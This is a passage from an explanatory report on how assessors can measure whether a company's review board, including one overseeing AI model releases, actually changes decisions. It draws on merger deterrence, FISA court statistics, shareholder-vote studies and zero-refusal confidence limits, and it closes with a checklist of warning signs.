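Competition authorities have the same problem. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, points out that an authority may have few cases because it is bad at detecting breaches or because it has deterred most of them. Surveys in the review suggest that merger control leads companies to abandon 4 to 18 per cent of potential mergers and restructure 2 to 15 per cent. In a 2007 survey of British lawyers, described by VoxEU, companies dropped or altered about five mergers for every one that the authorities blocked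 or modified.

A review board could commission a similar anonymous survey of executives and their lawyers. The answers would be rough, because respondents would have to guess what they would have done without the board. The British review found no practical method for estimating how much a particular intervention deters, so an assessor shouldn't simply multiply a board's refusals by five.

### Recording what management first wanted

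The most useful evidence is a record, made before the review, of what management intended to do. Without it, the company can claim that it would have accepted the board's conditions anyway, and the board can take credit for changes the company had already planned. A senior officer should therefore write down the price, terms and date the company would choose if there were no board, and give the board's secretary a dated copy. For a model release, the note should cover the planned tests and access limits. Such a note would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

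Management could ask at first for more than it wants so that the board appears to win a concession. To check for this, the secretary should compare the note with earlier emails and budget papers.

The share of government surveillance requests that the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court changes or refuses depends greatly on whether proposed or final applications are counted. The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before the final one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, modifying eight, or about 3 per cent. Of the 257 proposed applications, which also included a few for physical searches alone, it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely, so it changed or refused about 39 per cent.

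A review board could copy the rules behind the higher figure. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a proposal as refused if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it. The office counts a new reporting duty or a shorter period of surveillance as a modification, but not facts that the government adds to its own application because of the court's questions.

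A broader count would include those changes, but someone then has to decide what caused them. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge at the time, reported that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months. He admitted that deciding whether the court alone had caused a change could be "a judgment call". A review board should publish separate counts of the changes it ordered and the changes the company made after its questions. The Administrative Office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that a 2015 law requires the office to publish each year how many applications the court granted, modified and denied. A board's charter could impose a similar duty.

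A review can improve the paperwork without changing the decision. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee checks the evidence that government departments offer for new regulations. *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that the committee found 70 per cent of 122 assessments fit for purpose when departments first submitted them, and 95 per cent after review. The analysis improved greatly, but the committee doesn't rate the policy itself, so the figures don't show whether any minister changed a regulation. A review board should count changes to price, timing, terms or safeguards separately from changes that only improve the paperwork.

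Company boards' minutes have a similar limitation. *What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines the minutes of companies controlled by the Israeli government, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to NBER's summary of the same title. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3 per cent of the time, and on 99 per cent of issues they saw only one option. Yet in 63 per cent of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or did not vote with the chief executive. Their influence probably lies between 3.3 and 63 per cent, since a request for an update may change nothing, and a chief executive may drop an idea in private before it reaches the minutes.

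### Withdrawals, conditions, bypassed decisions and delay

The board can count withdrawn proposals only if it logs every case from the first notice. The log should include the company's reason for withdrawing and what happened over the following year. If an executive drops an investment after the board asks for a valuation, the board probably had some influence. It had none if the deal ended because the seller found another buyer, and very little if the same deal returns six months later as a supply contract.

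A condition should count as a change only after an outsider confirms that the company met it. The note of management's original intention can also be used here, to rule out conditions the company already planned to meet. The board should report what each condition achieved, such as money saved or days of testing added, because an adoption rate like that of Meta's Oversight Board doesn't show this.

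Decisions that bypassed the board are the hardest to find, because the board's files don't contain them. An outside accountant would have to compare the company's payments with the register of interests, and its list of model releases and funding rounds with the notices the board received. The accountant could then report what fraction of the decisions that met a trigger never reached the board. The accountant should also examine a random sample of decisions just below the trigger, because a company trying to avoid review would be most likely to put them there.

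To measure lost time, an assessor needs the dates of the first notice, the completed file, and the ruling, and the earliest date on which the company could otherwise have acted. If a seller needs 60 days to arrange a deal and the board rules in 30, the review hasn't delayed the deal. Time the company spends finding missing documents is not the board's fault, unless the board asked for documents it didn't need. Engineers may find a fault in a model during the delay, so an assessor should record what the company gained from the extra time as well as what it lost.

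### Comparisons over time and between companies

An assessor can compare a company's decisions before and after it created the board. This would require reconstructing the two or three years before the board existed from contracts, payments and minutes, because companies rarely keep a list of conflicted proposals until a board requires one. The recorded number of these proposals may therefore rise at first only because someone has started counting.

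The timing of a board's creation can also make its effect hard to judge. OpenAI created its audit committee just after the crisis over Altman's dismissal, when executives would probably have been more careful anyway. More ordinary years also tend to follow bad ones, so a company that sets up a board after a scandal may improve even if the board does nothing.

Comparing companies with and without boards is no easier, because companies choose whether to have one. Cautious founders may welcome a board but would have made fewer bad deals anyway, so the comparison would exaggerate the board's effect. A company under investigation may accept a board because its conflicts are unusually serious, which would make the board look less effective than it is. Some companies that most need a board may refuse one. VoxEU's *How mandatory shareholder voting prevents bad corporate acquisitions* suggests that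 the self-dealing and overconfidence behind bad acquisitions may also explain why companies don't adopt binding shareholder votes on them. There are too few frontier developers to separate these effects statistically.

The best evidence comes from rules that require review whether or not the company wants it. *Should Shareholders Have a Say on Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2021) examined acquisitions between 1992 and 2010. British listing rules required shareholders to approve an acquisition if the target was more than a quarter of the buyer's size by any of four measures, such as assets or profits. American rules did not require a vote based on the target's size. The study measured the average change in the buyer's market value, relative to the overall market, over the three days around the announcement.

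| | Larger acquisitions | Smaller acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (vote required only on larger acquisitions) | Gain of $47 million | Loss of $5 million |
| United States (no vote because of size) | Loss of $67 million | Loss of $12 million |

Counting refusals can miss the effect of a vote. British shareholders approved all the larger acquisitions in the sample, yet those deals did better than the smaller ones, while in the United States the larger deals did worse. General differences between the two countries can't easily explain this, because they should affect deals of both sizes. *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (2016), an earlier article by the same economists, puts British shareholders' total gain from deals with a compulsory vote at $13.6 billion. Buyers also paid smaller premiums for listed companies when they needed a vote, so the prospect of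 refusal may have made them bargain harder.

Becht and colleagues also checked whether British companies had kept deals just below the threshold to avoid a vote, and found no sign of it. Some American buyers do seem to have avoided a vote under a different rule, which requires one if a company issues many new shares to pay for an acquisition. They saved up cash beforehand so that they could issue fewer shares.

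An assessor can make the same check by listing a developer's insider deals by size and looking for a cluster just under $10 million, if that is the threshold for review. The assessor could not repeat the whole study, because it used 1,109 British and 10,037 American deals.

An assessor could more practically compare one board's binding and advisory work. For example, the European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the European Commission's impact assessments and its evaluations of existing policies. Officials must resubmit an assessment after a negative opinion but need not resubmit an evaluation, as Regelrådet (2025), Sweden's regulatory review council, notes. If a developer changed its plans much more often when its board's decision was binding, that would suggest the veto mattered. The assessor would still have to allow for binding cases usually being more important.

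### What 30 approvals can show

Suppose a review board has approved all of its first 30 proposals. If the reviews are independent and each has the same probability *p* of ending in refusal, the probability of no refusals is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, give the general solution for *n* cases:

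upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a board approves all of its first 30 proposals, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its long-run refusal rate is 9.5 per cent. Doctors often use a shortcut, 3/*n*, which gives 10 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for surgical complications. Thirty approvals in a row are therefore compatible with a board that would refuse nearly one proposal in ten over the long run, or one that would never refuse any.

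A board that refuses 5 per cent of proposals on average would still approve 30 in a row about a fifth of the time. An assessor would need to see 149 approvals without a refusal to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true refusal rate is below 2 per cent. That would take more than seven years at 20 cases a year and about 30 years at five.

Even the refusal rates at Company A and Company B are uncertain. One refusal in 50 gives a two-sided 95 per cent interval of about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent for the true rate, so one board could be much stricter than the other.

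Reviews at a single company are also not really independent of one another, because the same executives appear before the same members and everyone learns from earlier rulings. An assessor usually learns less from 30 related cases than from 30 independent ones, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the number of cases suggests.

The calculation doesn't show whether any proposal deserved refusal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that when a medical trial finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An assessor could choose five approved cases and have a new valuer or engineer examine them without knowing the board's ruling. If the board had missed serious faults in two of the five, that would be more informative than the refusal rate. An auditor could also submit an invented bad proposal, as US investigators did with ethics committees, though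 someone at the developer would have to help make it convincing.

### A checklist for assessors

Because there are so few cases, an assessor has to rely heavily on documents. Each warning sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the board is weak.

| Warning sign | Document that would reveal it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
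| Late notice | The board's log of notices, compared with the first email or draft terms for each deal | Talks became serious only shortly before the notice |
| Missing files | The board's requests and the company's replies, compared with the certificate that the file was complete | The charter allows the company to withhold the document |
| Reappointment after compliant votes | Members' voting records, compared with reappointment letters | The members who dissented did not want another term |
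| Unpublished reasons | The full list of rulings, compared with those the board has published | The board is still removing trade secrets |
| Unused powers | The board's accounts, interview records and list of cases it called in itself | No case needed an outside expert |
| Rules amended after a dispute | Dated versions of the board's charter and the company's certificate, compared with the case log | The dispute exposed a real fault in the rules |

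Reappointments can suggest whether a company is removing dissenters, even on a small board. Suppose three of nine members vote against the company in an important case, and the company later replaces those three. If it had chosen three members at random, the chance of picking exactly those three would be one in 84. An assessor who sees this pattern should ask who decided on the replacements and when.

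Outsiders can check some of these signs without the company's help. Certificates of incorporation are on file with the state, and changes in membership are usually public. Late notices could be public too. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee lists its "Statements of Lateness" alongside its opinions in its *Summary of published RPC opinions and statements*. To see the other documents, including the company's own emails and accounts, the assessor needs a right of access in the board's charter. The best case to start with is the one where the company had the most money at stake, because it then had the strongest reason to notify the board late, withhold a file or change the rules.
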